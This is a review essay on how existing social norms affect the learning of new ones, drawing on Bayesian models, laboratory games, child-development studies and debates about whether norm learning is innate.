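Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, use the idea to explain how people interpret new rules. An act-based rule forbids people from causing an outcome, and a consequence-based rule also forbids them from allowing it. For example, an act-based rule about a care home's garden gate would forbid staff from leaving it open, while a consequence-based rule would also require them to shut it when somebody else has left it open. Earlier work found that after seeing one person break a rule on purpose, people take the rule to be act-based.

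An innate bias would explain why people tend to assume that a new rule is act-based. Ayars and Nichols suggest instead that most of the rules people have learned are act-based, so people have formed the overhypothesis that rules usually are. The two accounts make the same prediction for a person with an ordinary history and differ only when someone changes the rules a learner sees beforehand. Ayars and Nichols did this in three experiments, and the results fit the overhypothesis account.

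In a *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (2023), May doubts that act-based rules make up as large a share of everyday rules as they seem to. He points out that people often wrong each other through omissions and side effects, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. If he is right, the break-even argument implies that expecting rules to be act-based helps a learner less.

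Another explanation needs no earlier rules. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues appeal to the size principle, which says that when several hypotheses fit the evidence, the evidence most favors the one that allows the fewest possibilities. May illustrates this with a friend who picks a die with between six and ten sides and rolls it twelve times, always getting less than six. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but a particular number comes up with probability 1/6 on the six-sided die and 1/10 on the ten-sided one, so each roll multiplies the odds of the six-sided die over the ten-sided one by 1.67. After twelve rolls, the six-sided die is about 460 times as probable as the ten-sided one, if both were equally probable at the start.

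Rules can be nested in the same way. Every violation of the act-based gate rule also violates the consequence-based one, which covers more cases. If the broader rule covers twice as many, each violation that fits both rules doubles the odds of the narrower one, as in the trolley example. This inference is reliable only if the violations a learner hears about are a fair sample. If the staff criticise people for leaving the gate open but never for walking past an open gate, the learner will wrongly conclude that walking past is allowed.

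A learner with no norms could use the size principle equally well, so people's quick inference of narrow rules is not evidence that earlier norms help them. Detecting a prior requires comparing people with a model that has none. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, made this comparison for inferences about whom a rule applies to. Adults and children inferred that a rule applied to everyone, rather than just one group, more often than an unbiased Bayesian learner would. They seem to have started with an expectation about this, though the comparison does not show whether it came from norms they had learned earlier.

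Learners might also form general beliefs about values instead of kinds of rules. Kleiman-Weiner et al. (2017) describe a moral theory as a set of weights a person gives to abstract principles for taking other people's interests into account, and use hierarchical Bayesian inference to model how a learner infers these weights from sparse observations. A care worker who learned that her care home gives great weight to the needs of frail residents could predict a good deal about who gets help first, but not its rules about cups.

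### Recognising the context

Malle and colleagues suggest that a few recognised norms can identify a context and so predict its other norms. They give no calculation, but the idea fits the odds form of Bayes' rule. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be in a library, a boardroom or a restaurant. It sees signs of a norm that is in force in 80% of libraries, 10% of boardrooms and 10% of restaurants. The probability that it is in a library rises from 33% to 80%. If it then sees signs of a second norm with the same figures, and the two norms occur independently within each kind of place, the odds of library to boardroom to restaurant become 0.64 to 0.01 to 0.01, and the probability of a library rises to 97%. The other norms the robot has stored for libraries also become more probable.

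This works best if norms are specific to their contexts, because a norm found in every context does not help identify any of them. Prescriptions should therefore be more useful for identifying a context than prohibitions, which were less specific in the scene studies.

If prior norms help through context inference, the benefit should disappear when an experimenter tells all the learners where they are, because they no longer need to infer it. An overhypothesis about objects that hold places would still help. Context inference should also lead learners to acquire a place's norms together, so the learning curves for those norms should jump at the same moment.

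But the robot can only predict norms that it has stored for libraries. In another country, it would predict the norms of libraries at home and miss any norm that exists only in the new country. Watching others would at least reveal a wrong prediction. Malle and colleagues also argue that a robot confined to a nursing home could recognise its surroundings much faster by looking for a few telling signs instead of scanning every feature. That would save processing time, which is different from needing fewer observations to learn a norm.

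### Learning to learn

Practice in learning norms may improve the learning procedure itself, so that a learner gets more from each observation. In the trolley example, this would raise the likelihood ratio. Suppose an experienced worker has learned to watch for the most informative moments, so that each observation multiplies the odds by 4 instead of 2. With equal priors, she reaches odds of 64:7 after three observations instead of six, since 4³ = 2⁶ = 64. The better procedure also reduces the harm from a wrong prior. Starting from odds of 1:29, she needs five observations instead of nine.

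A practised observer could tell a norm from a preference by two signs: people follow a norm even when they would rather not, and they all do so similarly. Malle and colleagues give the example of an ice-cream stand at the beach, where people wait in line although everybody would rather be served at once. They wait in much the same way, but they eat their ice cream in all sorts of ways. These signs are useful for learning any norm that makes people do something they would rather not do.

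Learning to learn therefore predicts that unrelated earlier norms help as much as related ones, as long as they gave the same practice. It also predicts a steeper learning curve, whereas an expectation about content mainly gives a higher starting point. The expectation that all members follow the same rule is harder to distinguish from learning to learn, because both let the learner infer more from each observation. One could separate them by moving her to a community whose members disagree, where the expectation of uniformity would mislead her but her skill at judging what people give up and asking the right people would not.

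A procedure may be easier to learn than a collection of rules because the learner can use it everywhere. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* offers some loose support. Participants faced 13 moral dilemmas and saw the outcomes of their choices. They changed more when weighing costs and benefits led to good outcomes than when following rules did. One explanation in the paper is that cost–benefit reasoning is a single strategy, while the relevant rule differed between dilemmas. However, the participants were learning which way of deciding leads to good outcomes, not what a community expects.

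### Interference from old norms

An old norm can also slow a learner down after she has worked out the new one. The care worker may know that the cups decide the order and still turn to the man standing in front, because years of queues where people stand in line have made that response automatic. With this kind of interference, the old norm comes to mind first even though she believes the new one, whereas in the Bayesian model she is slow because she doubts the new norm.

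In a simple model of competition, each norm's strength is the number of times a learner has practised it, and the chance that she follows the new norm is its share of the total strength. To follow the new norm 90% of the time, she must have practised it nine times as often as the old one, which means 90 repetitions if she practised the old norm ten times and 180 if she practised it twenty times. Under Bayesian updating, halving the prior odds of the true norm in the trolley example adds only one observation. The repetitions needed under competition therefore grow in proportion to practice of the old norm, while the observations needed under Bayesian updating grow with the logarithm of the prior odds against the true norm. Real memory probably follows neither rule exactly, but the difference is large enough for an experiment to detect.

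If old norms interfere with new ones, people should also keep making errors after they can state the new norm correctly, and make more of them when they are in a hurry or when the scene strongly resembles the old one. The new norm might also interfere with the old one. For example, a worker who returns home, where people stand in line, could start looking for cups. An experimenter who only asks participants what the rule is would miss these effects.

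How a machine stores norms partly determines whether they interfere with each other. Malle and colleagues point out that systems which learn only to match people's behaviour or avoid their sanctions don't represent the norms themselves, so they cannot detect that two norms conflict. A machine that stores the standing queue and the cups as separate instructions, each tied to a context, can detect the conflict and keep both, but it still has to learn where each one applies.

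### What no prior can do

No prior speeds up the learning of every possible norm, because probabilities must add up to one and raising some means lowering others. For the eight trolley rules, if each is equally likely to be the true one, no prior is faster even on average than having no expectations, which means giving all eight rules equal priors. Before rounding, the number of observations needed for a rule with prior pᵢ is log₂ of 9(1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ, so the average over the eight rules is lowest when the product of all the fractions (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ is lowest. Each 1 − pᵢ is the sum of the seven other priors, and a sum of seven positive numbers is at least seven times their geometric mean. Multiplying these eight inequalities together shows that the product is at least 7⁸, and it equals 7⁸ only when the priors are equal.

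The content of earlier norms can therefore help an agent learn new ones only where some kinds of norms are more common than others or tend to occur together. This can include arbitrary norms, since a worker who knew the other norms of the house could suspect the cup rule. Content doesn't help with a purely arbitrary norm, which is unrelated even to the community's other norms. An agent can still learn such a norm faster with a better learning procedure, or by knowing that everyone in the community follows the same rule.

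The models prove that existing norms can make a new one quicker to learn and specify the conditions for this, but they don't prove that people or machines meet those conditions. Kemp and colleagues present their model as an account of what a rational learner should conclude from the data, and explicitly not as a description of mental processes. The models can't be used to derive how often a real community's next norm resembles its earlier ones, how strongly a newcomer expects it to, or how much she learns from each observation. With a prior of 0.8 on the right family, the saving was two observations out of six. An experiment on a single norm would need many participants to detect an effect of that size, and would have to vary the earlier norms to identify its cause.

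## Laboratory experiments on people learning norms in succession

In a laboratory, people can learn one norm and then another within minutes, and the experimenter decides which comes first. Hertz (2021), in *Learning how to behave*, came close to the question by having people play a computer game in which the norm changed halfway through. (Malle and Scheutz's paper has the same main title but is a different work.)

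### A game in which the norm changes

Hertz's 276 participants played an online game in which each moved a coloured square around a grid and collected stars alongside three other squares controlled by bots. On each turn, a player could move one step or give up the move to "zap" along a row or column. For 147 participants, a zap put anyone it hit out of play for three turns. For the other 129, it gave the target a small star worth a tenth of an ordinary one.

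All three bots followed the same norm. In the harmful version, they either zapped players who were heading for a star or never zapped anyone. In the helpful version, they either zapped regularly or never did. After 70 turns, three new bots in different colours replaced them and followed the opposite norm, while zaps kept the same effect.

Hertz measured how often participants zapped when another player stood in their row or column. In the first half, people zapped more among bots that zapped than among bots that refrained, whether zaps did harm or good. The bots' behaviour accounted for about 12% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. In the second half, people moved towards the new norm in three of the four groups. The fourth group, which went from bots that zapped harmfully to bots that refrained, kept zapping at much the same rate.

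To explain this, Hertz fitted models of how participants estimate the probability that a bot will zap. After each observation of a bot, the estimate changes as follows:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (observation − old estimate)

The observation counts as 1 if the bot zapped and as 0 if it could have zapped but refrained. In the best-fitting model, people have one learning rate for zaps and another for refraining. What one bot does also changes their estimates for the others, to a degree that the model calls attribution to the group. An attribution of 1 means that people treat the act as typical of all the bots, and 0.5 means that it tells them nothing about the others. These are the average values for the participants who zapped at least once:

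| | Harmful zaps | Helpful zaps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before any observation | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Learning rate when a bot zaps | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Learning rate when a bot refrains | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Attribution to the group when a bot zaps | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Attribution to the group when a bot refrains | 0.57 | 0.71 |

People learned least from seeing a bot refrain from harm. Suppose somebody expects a bot to zap with a probability of 0.9, and it never does. At a learning rate of 0.12, she must watch it refrain 18 times before her estimate falls below 0.1. Somebody new to the game, who starts at 0.45, needs 12 observations. In the other direction, five harmful zaps raise an estimate from 0.1 to above 0.9. (These calculations ignore what she learns from the other two bots.) By these figures, the old norm adds six observations, but even a newcomer, with no earlier norm to overcome, learns the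 norm of refraining slowly.

Hertz's design can show an old norm interfering with learning a new one, but it is badly suited to showing an old norm helping. The second norm was always the opposite of the first, so the content of the first could only mislead. Participants may also have become better at reading the bots, but interference could have hidden this. For each norm, one group encountered it first and another encountered it second, so comparing the two groups would give the total effect of the first half. That effect combines the old norm's influence with practice at the game, and no group spent the first half under an unrelated norm, which would have separated the two.

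The results also don't show how fast people learned, because the zapping rates are averages over 70 turns and Hertz fitted one set of learning rates to both halves. Fitting each half separately would give a rough first test of whether people learned the second norm at a different rate from the first.

Harmful zapping may have persisted for reasons that have little to do with norms. A harmful zap removes a rival from the race for a star, and people zapped more from the start when zaps did harm. Someone who had discovered this tactic had a reason to keep using it among bots that never zapped back. Participants also saw no sign that anyone objected to their behavior. Hertz studied descriptive norms, which concern what other people do, so the experiment covers how common a behavior is but not the demand that people conform to it.

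### Learning how a group punishes

A newcomer must also learn a community's informal rules about how to react to norm violations. Psychologists call these rules metanorms. In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can learn a metanorm from reactions to some violations and apply it to other violations.

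The 314 participants, 293 of them women, lived in Quebec. Each read 17 descriptions of violations, such as a person swearing at her children's daycare, and rated how inappropriate the behaviour was. They also chose whether they would do nothing, speak badly of the person to someone else (gossip), avoid the person in future (exclusion) or make a derogatory remark (confrontation). They then read 22 new descriptions. For each, they guessed how an anonymous earlier participant had reacted, and then saw that person's answer. The researchers had selected the answers so that 15 of the 22 showed the same punishment, which was gossip for one group, exclusion for another and confrontation for the third. Finally, participants judged the original 17 violations again.

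Each punishment became more popular, most of all in the group that had observed it:

| Punishment | Probability of choosing it in the group that observed it, before and after | Change in odds against doing nothing, same group | Change in odds, other two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip | 2.6% to 6.0% | × 2.6 | × 1.4 and × 1.4 |
| Exclusion | 1.2% to 2.7% | × 2.4 | × 1.4 and × 1.6 |
| Confrontation | 1.0% to 1.6% | × 1.8 | × 1.2 and × 1.2 |

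The probabilities come from a statistical model and are lower than the raw rates, such as the 12% of cases in which participants chose gossip at the start. The increase in gossip was significantly larger than in both other groups, while the increases in exclusion and confrontation were significantly larger than in only one of them.

Participants had never seen anybody react to the 17 violations, so they can't have copied a reaction to a particular act and must have learned something more general about how people punish. An agent that learns this way saves effort, because a few observations cover many later cases. But the shift was small. People who had seen others gossip in 68% of cases still rarely chose to gossip themselves. They were asked what they themselves would do, so they may have learned the group's habit without adopting it. Their 22 guesses would measure learning better and provide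 a learning curve, but Désilets and colleagues do not report how the guesses changed.

Désilets and colleagues suggest that participants learned to punish with gossip most easily because they already used it most, which would be a case of existing norms helping with a new one. The odds give this explanation little support. Exclusion was the rarest punishment at the start, at 5% of choices, but its odds rose almost as much as those of gossip. Confrontation was twice as common as exclusion, but its odds rose the least.

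Ratings of inappropriateness hardly changed, so people adjusted how they would enforce norms without changing what they disapproved of. Knowing a metanorm could still speed up later learning. A care worker who finds out that her colleagues complain about mistakes behind people's backs will not mistake their silence for approval. The experiment did not then teach participants a new norm, so it could not show whether this happens.

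People revise their opinions of familiar behaviour when they learn how common it is. In *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) asked 2,671 people in six studies to rate whether others approve of certain behaviours and whether those behaviours are moral, before and after reading that either 20% or 80% of people engage in them. Ratings shifted more for behaviours involving fairness or conventions than for those involving harm or personal preferences.

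Existing norms about harm may therefore slow a learner down. People may start with strong priors about harm that would change given enough evidence. Or they may think that the wrongness of harm does not depend on what others do, as the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of moral norms implies, in which case no statistic about other people would persuade them. The participants received one figure per behaviour, which is too little to distinguish between these explanations.

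### How earlier rules change the reading of a new one

Ayars and Nichols's experiments on overhypotheses come closer to varying the norms a person already has. In the first, some participants learned three rules that prohibited allowing an outcome, while others learned three that prohibited only producing it. Everybody then learned a new rule. Those who had learned the broader rules were more likely to think that the new one also prohibited allowing the outcome. Both groups had learned the same number of rules, so practice can't explain the difference.

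In the second experiment, people who had learned three of the broader rules were more likely to read the new rule broadly than people who had learned only one, as the hierarchical model predicts. In the third, participants who saw examples of laws that also punish accidents became more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents too.

Ayars and Nichols measured how people interpreted the new rule, not how many violations they had to see before they got it right. Learning speed still needs to be tested, both with new rules that match the earlier ones and with rules that don't.

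Earlier rules can also affect what people infer about acts that no rule mentions. In the experiments in *Unspoken Rules* (2018), participants learned either a few prohibitions or a few permissions. Those who learned prohibitions assumed that anything not forbidden was allowed, while those who learned permissions assumed that anything not permitted was forbidden. People who learned one rule of each kind tended to assume that unmentioned acts were allowed, but less so if an act could do harm.

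A visitor who reads a list of things forbidden in a care home would thus infer that she may do everything else. She can then answer many questions without further observation, but she will be misled if the list is incomplete. The residents probably never wrote down the order of the cups, for example, so she would conclude that she may take her snack whenever she likes.

Partington and colleagues studied another part of a norm, the community it applies to. Their 480 adult participants saw an island with about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups. About a third of each group wore ribbons. Participants learned from a video that four ribbon wearers, all from the same group, were each breaking a rule. They then judged whether a ribbon wearer from the other group was breaking it too.

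The researchers varied the size of the group from which the four came, which by the size principle should change the answers. If the rule covers the whole island, the chance that four randomly picked violators all belong to a group making up 20% of the population is 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625. For a group of 80% it is 41%, so the evidence for a narrow rule is much weaker. The table compares the adults' answers with those of a Bayesian model that starts with no preference between a narrow and a broad rule:

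| Size of the violators' group | Broad rule, according to the model | Broad rule, according to adults | Prior that would produce the adults' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 28% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | 91% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 69% |
| 100% | 50% | 70% | 70% |

Adults responded to group size in the right direction. The last column, calculated from the other figures using Bayes' rule, suggests that a prior for inclusive rules only partly explains why they favoured such rules. A prior of about 70% fits the answers for large groups, but to fit those for the smallest group, adults would have had to be almost certain of an inclusive rule from the start. They probably have a moderate prior and give the evidence less weight than the model does. The clearest sign of a prior is that 70% of adults' answers were inclusive on the island with only one group, where the evidence favours neither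 kind of rule.

The researchers mention that this prior could be an overhypothesis, learned from norms that apply to nearly everyone. However, the youngest participants showed the largest bias, whereas one might expect a learned prior to grow stronger as people learn more norms. When the violators came from the 20% group, children aged five and six applied the rule to the other group in 66% of cases, while those aged seven and eight did so in 38% and adults in 28%. Perhaps children first learn norms that apply to everybody and discover the exceptions later. Younger children may also pay less attention to proportions.

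Every participant went through the procedure twice, first with ribbons and then with hats, and the violators came from the same group both times. People who had decided that the ribbon rule applied to one group had some reason to expect the same of the hat rule. The published results combine the two rounds, so they do not show whether learning the first rule affected how people learned the second. Analyzing the rounds separately could provide a small test of this.

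### Conventions that people carry to new partners

Two people who communicate repeatedly soon develop their own conventions. In *The Emergence of Social Norms and Conventions* (2018), Hawkins, Goodman and Goldstone review experiments in which one player describes or draws an object and the other must identify it. Pairs begin with conventions they share with the wider population, using long descriptions or detailed drawings that a stranger could understand. With repetition and feedback, they move to short labels and simple sketches that outsiders interpret poorly. The existing conventions let them succeed from the start while they work out more efficient ones.

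If the experimenters replace the receiver with a stranger, the sender goes back to the long messages. Players therefore treat what they learned with one partner as specific to that partner. But in small groups where everyone played with everyone else in turn, people grew more willing to start with the convention from their previous pairing, until the whole group shared it. This fits the hierarchical model, in which a learner needs evidence from several partners before expecting the next one to behave the same way. The advantage comes from reusing the conventions themselves, so it disappears if the next partner belongs to a community with different ones.

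One pair in the review shows how connections between conventions could help a newcomer learn them. All the sketches these two players made for ideas related to university education contained a filled diamond, and most of their sketches for activities had parallel squiggly lines. A newcomer who had worked out both signs could probably guess that a sketch containing them meant lecturing, even if she had never seen it before. If the players had used an unrelated sketch for each idea, knowing the same number of sketches would not help her guess a new one. Hawkins and colleagues present the pair as an illustration and do not report a test with newcomers.

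Conventions of this kind also differ from norms because both partners want the receiver to understand, so neither needs to demand that the other comply. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the distinction is not always clear. Driving on the usual side of the road began as a way to coordinate, but people now condemn anyone who drives on the other side as reckless.

### Learning the norms of an unfamiliar culture from feedback

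Psychologists Krishna Savani, Michael Morris and their colleagues measure learning speed directly. *Metacognition fosters cultural learning* (Morris, Savani and Fincher, 2020) describes a task in which participants face many simulated encounters with people from a new culture. Participants choose how to act in each encounter and receive feedback, so the experimenters can follow their progress from trial to trial.

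The group has mostly looked for differences between people that explain why some learn faster. *Experiential learning of cultural norms* (Savani and colleagues, 2022) argues that the right response often depends on subtle and complex conditions, so newcomers need implicit aptitude, such as skill at recognising patterns, as well as explicit reasoning. According to MIT Sloan's summary of seven experiments, people with higher implicit aptitude learned complex norms better, although IQ predicts performance in many other domains. Morris and colleagues also studied metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, both by comparing people who differ in it and by prompting it.

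Attitudes seem to matter too. In five studies reported in *Learning the Norms of a New Culture* (Madan, Savani and Morris, 2019), people who believed more strongly that they could improve at learning new cultures learned faster over 50 to 80 trials of feedback. Their later conference abstract (2020) reports that people with a greater sense of power or a stronger national identity also learned faster.

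The result for national identity is surprising if one expects home norms to interfere with foreign ones, since people who identify strongly with their country might then learn more slowly. But identifying with a country is different from knowing many of its norms, and it may go with confidence or effort. The other findings concern how people learn, so they support the idea that a better learning procedure makes any norm quicker to learn. They don't show that earlier norms improve the procedure, because someone may be good at recognising patterns for reasons unrelated to the norms she knows.

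The same task would suit the decisive experiment, which would vary the number or connectedness of people's earlier norms and measure how fast they learn the next one. Five web searches on this topic found no such experiment. One may exist, because none of the searches was specifically for such an experiment and they did not include PubMed or arXiv.

### A framework that speeds up memory

*Schemas and Memory Consolidation* (Tse and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment of this form with rats. Each of six food flavours was matched to one place in an arena. A rat tasted a flavour and then had to dig for more at the matching place. The rats took weeks to learn the six flavour-place pairs. They were then given a single trial on each of two new pairs, and they remembered both the next day.

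Tse and colleagues explain this with a schema, a framework of connected memories into which new ones fit. They also trained rats in an arena where the pairs kept changing, which gave them practice at the task without a stable framework. In that arena, one trial was not enough for the rats to learn a new pair. This condition serves the same purpose as the group with unrelated norms in the decisive experiment.

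The pairs were arbitrary, so a rat that knew six of them could not work out where the seventh flavour belonged. The schema must have helped the rats remember the new pair once they had encountered it. The formal models of norm learning leave out this kind of help because they assume a Bayesian learner, which never forgets an observation. If norms work in the same way, a care worker who could never have guessed the cup norm might still remember it after seeing it once, because she already knows the norms for the snack trolley, the counter and the residents' seats.

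This result may not carry over to norms, for several reasons. The new pairs did not contradict the old ones, but a new norm often contradicts an old one. For example, a robot that has learned to be quiet in a patient's room must also learn to announce itself. The rats also received clear feedback, because they either found food or did not, whereas a person who sees a row of cups must first work out that the row matters, and then where and for whom the norm holds. Finally, all the places in the arena were part of one space, so each new place had a fixed position relative to those the rats already knew. Researchers have not shown that a person's norms are connected in a similar way.

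The rats also learned the new pairs in an arena they had known for weeks, so they are more like a care worker learning one more norm after two months in the same home than one who has just arrived from another home. If the analogy holds, the established worker will need fewer corrections to learn a norm introduced in her third month than an equally arbitrary one introduced in her first week.

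## Observations of children and of people entering a new culture

A three-year-old knows few norms compared with an adult, while a migrant arrives with norms learned in another country. Yet young children learn arbitrary rules quickly in experiments, which suggests that an agent does not need a large stock of norms to learn new ones quickly.

### How fast young children pick up a rule

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, taught invented games to 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds from German daycare centres. In one game, called daxing, an adult used a wooden bat to push a block across a board into a gutter. The adult also tipped the board so that the block slid into the gutter, and treated this as a mistake. After the child had taken a turn, a puppet announced that it was going to dax and tipped the board. In the control condition, the adult had presented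 both actions as equally acceptable, and the puppet said only that it was going to show the child something.

Three-year-olds objected in normative language, such as "It does not go like this!", more often when tipping the board was a mistake than when it was not. Two-year-olds showed no reliable difference on this strict measure. When the researchers also counted commands such as "Take the stick!", children objected more to mistakes, and the two age groups did not differ reliably.

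A second study, with 24 other three-year-olds, tested whether children learn where a rule applies. The children first built with blocks, then learned a game in which one block served as a die and determined whether a player could put another block into a hole in a wall. Max then came in and built with the blocks. Children protested much more if he had said he would play the game than if he had said he would build. They had learned the game's rule and that it did not apply to somebody who wasn't playing.

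These children had received instruction and had played the games themselves. Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, removed the instruction. In their first experiment, 48 three-year-olds saw an adult take two objects out of a bag and do something pointless with them, such as pulling one towards her with a hooked stick. For a third of the children, the adult made eye contact and said "Look!" before acting. Another third watched a stranger at the next table do the same thing on purpose, and the rest saw the stranger do it by accident. Each child then had a turn with the objects, and a puppet moved them differently to much the same effect. In a second experiment, the objects were rubbish from a bin bag, including a damaged snail shell and a piece of bark, so nothing about them suggested a proper use.

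Schmidt and colleagues concluded that children of this age infer norms from a single demonstration, even when the adult gives no sign that a norm exists, and enforce them on others.

Learning can't be faster than this, but the children were wrong, since nobody had a norm about pulling bark with a branch. Suppose a child sees ten deliberate actions in a day, two of which follow norms. If she takes all ten for norms, she learns both real norms from one example each but is wrong about the other eight. She is then 20% accurate at telling norms from other behaviour, which doesn't meet any reasonable criterion. A slower learner who waits for somebody to object would be more accurate.

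If each observation doubles the odds of the true rule, as in the trolley example, a learner can be more than 90% sure of the rule after one observation only if she was already at least 82% sure. Either three-year-olds strongly expect deliberate actions to follow norms, or they protest when they are less than 90% sure. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

Children distinguish norms from preferences when told which is which. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021), in *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, asked 104 children aged three and a half to choose items for a tea party. An adult or another child then recommended different items, either as the conventional choice or as a personal favourite. The children gave up their own choice more often for a convention than for a preference, even when the recommendation came from another child.

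Another objection to the experiments with games is that the rules of a game may not be norms. Such rules define the game, so someone who moves a chess queen like a knight is no longer playing chess. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that studies of such rules therefore reveal little about how children come to understand social norms, which people negotiate as they interact. The objection applies less to the experiments of Schmidt and colleagues, in which the adult did not present the action as part of a game.

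### Beginners who already know something

These results make it unlikely that a learner needs an adult's stock of norms to pick up a simple one quickly, but earlier norms may still make a difference. A three-year-old in daycare has lived with rules about shoes, meals and toys for much of her life. Both experiments also began with warm-up tasks in which the puppet made practical mistakes and the child could correct it. Schmidt and colleagues excluded three children who never corrected the puppet. Children could have learned from these tasks that there were right ways to do things in the experiment, although this would not explain differences between conditions.

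Younger children have had less time to learn norms. In Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2019), *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others*, toddlers learned a simple game-like action from an adult and then corrected people who did something else. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, tested 11-month-olds and measured how much their pupils widened, a sign of surprise. The infants were surprised when a group disapproved of someone who acted like the others or approved of someone who acted differently. They therefore expected conformity to bring approval at an age when they do not yet react to violations themselves. This expectation is part of normative competence and is useful for learning any norm.

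None of these studies varied how many norms the children knew. Comparing children of different ages is no substitute, because older children also have better language and memory.

Learning all the norms of a community takes much longer than learning one rule. According to *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, differences between societies in how generously children share begin to grow when the children are about seven to ten. Some of this delay may be in children's willingness to follow the norm rather than their knowledge of it. In an experiment the paper describes, German children aged six to nine shared more when told to share as they thought they should than when told to share as they wished, so they evidently knew of a norm that they did not always follow. Measuring learning by compliance would therefore make children seem to learn the norm later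 than they did.

### Why children are so quick

Sripada and Stich (2012), in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, propose that people learn norms through an innate mechanism that evolved for this purpose, starts early in life and runs automatically. It detects signs that a norm exists, works out the norm's content and stores it. A second mechanism then motivates people to comply with the stored norms and to punish violators.

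Sripada and Stich base their case on several facts that, taken together, they find hard to explain by general learning. Every known society has norms, including isolated ones, and in every society nearly everyone acquires the norms of the local group. Children distinguish norms from other social rules between the ages of three and five. They also get angry at violators, although adults seldom, if ever, teach them to. A child who learns that hitting babies is wrong does not also have to be taught how to feel towards someone who hits one.

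Heyes (2024), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, replies that none of these facts requires a mechanism specific to norms. Reading is important and widespread in many societies, but writing is too recent for people to have evolved a mechanism for reading. Societies that face similar problems may develop norms independently. Early development is evidence of innateness only if children show a skill before they could have learned it from their surroundings, and adults unintentionally reveal a lot about norms through casual remarks and emotional reactions.

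In Heyes's account, young children learn norms through the same processes they use to learn to reach for toys. They repeat what brings hugs and smiles, and they like what is familiar. Later, largely through conversation, they learn to reason explicitly about what people may and must do. Heyes calls this reasoning a cognitive gadget, a mental skill that children build through social interaction and inherit through culture rather than genes.

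Experiments support the general part of her account. Children aged 4 to 13 who heard that a group usually listens to one kind of music disapproved of a member who listened to another, and some explained that this was "not allowed". A mechanism dedicated to norms should not confuse what is common with what is required, as these children seemed to. Another study found that people use the same dopamine-dependent brain processes to learn what a group prefers and to learn which of two boxes yields points.

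Heyes also reinterprets the protests against the puppet. She suggests that a child who has just seen one action finds a different one unexpected and therefore unpleasant. The child says "No!" or "must" because these words have changed people's behaviour before, and need not have any rule in mind. Heyes proposes two tests. If she is right, the protests should decrease when experimenters make the puppet's action as familiar as the adult's, and reverse when they first reward children for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If children are applying a rule, neither change should matter much.

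The second study by Rakoczy and colleagues limits the simplest version of this reading, because familiarity of the action alone can't explain its results. The children had built with the blocks themselves, so Max's building was familiar, and he built in the same way in both conditions. Yet the children protested mainly when he had said he would dax. Heyes could answer that they had learned to expect certain moves after the word "dax", and that building violated this expectation. General learning can produce such an expectation, but the child must then have tied it to an activity, which is a good part of knowing a norm.

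The evidence for general learning is stronger than the evidence for a dedicated mechanism, because researchers have measured the processes Heyes cites, while Sripada and Stich infer their mechanism from what it would explain. General learning still may not be sufficient. Infants link conformity with approval at 11 months, which leaves little time to learn that link, though 11 months of seeing smiles and frowns may be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that whether norm learning is innate and whether it is automatic are separate questions, so the answer may combine parts of both accounts.

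### What each account implies about earlier norms

Sripada and Stich sketch a mechanism that learns norms and passes them to a store. They describe no way for stored norms to help the mechanism learn new ones, so if their sketch is right, knowing more norms would do little to speed up learning.

Sripada and Stich discuss some theorists' view that people acquire moral norms somewhat as the linguist Noam Chomsky thinks they acquire grammar, by setting a limited number of innate switches according to what they hear. If one switch governed several norms, a learner who had observed one of them would know something about the others. Earlier norms would then speed up later learning within the same community, even though the learning system was innate. Sripada and Stich treat this as an open question.

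Earlier norms matter more in Heyes's account. She argues that children who had never formed habits of following and enforcing norms would struggle to grasp what others expect, because those expectations would explain little in the children's own experience. A rule about helping makes sense to a child who already helps and feels uneasy when she doesn't. Early norms thus prepare children to learn explicit ones, and talking about norms improves their reasoning about them. Heyes cites a study of 10- to 15-year-olds in which the quality of conversations about moral questions with parents and friends predicted later moral development.

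In the three-group experiment, practice with unrelated norms should therefore help more if Heyes is right. Practice at reading other people, with no norms involved, might also help more in that case.

General learning also allows old norms to carry over in a narrow way. Heyes describes economic games in which people gave more to others after experiencing institutions that effectively punish stinginess, but did not become more willing to punish stingy players themselves. They seem to have brought a habit of giving into the new situation without a general belief that people ought to give, so the habit would help little in learning a norm about something else.

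Sripada and Stich also suggest that the learning mechanism may gradually switch itself off after adolescence. An adult migrant would then learn slowly because of her age, however many norms she already knew. Interference also predicts that older migrants will learn slowly, since they have practised their old norms for longer. But if the mechanism has switched off, an older migrant should be slow to learn even norms that have no counterpart at home, whereas interference should slow her only where an old norm competes.

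### Moving to another country

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *How we learn social norms*, describe three stages in which a newcomer learns a norm. She first predicts what the norm is, using cues from the place, the people and any instructions. She then acts on that prediction and uses people's smiles or frowns to correct it. Finally, she internalises the norm, so that she follows it even when people around her don't.

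Zhang and colleagues write that, at the first stage, knowing the norms of a similar situation helps people learn faster, but they cite no experiment for this. At the second stage, they think moderate errors help learning, while large ones may hinder it by causing mental conflict.

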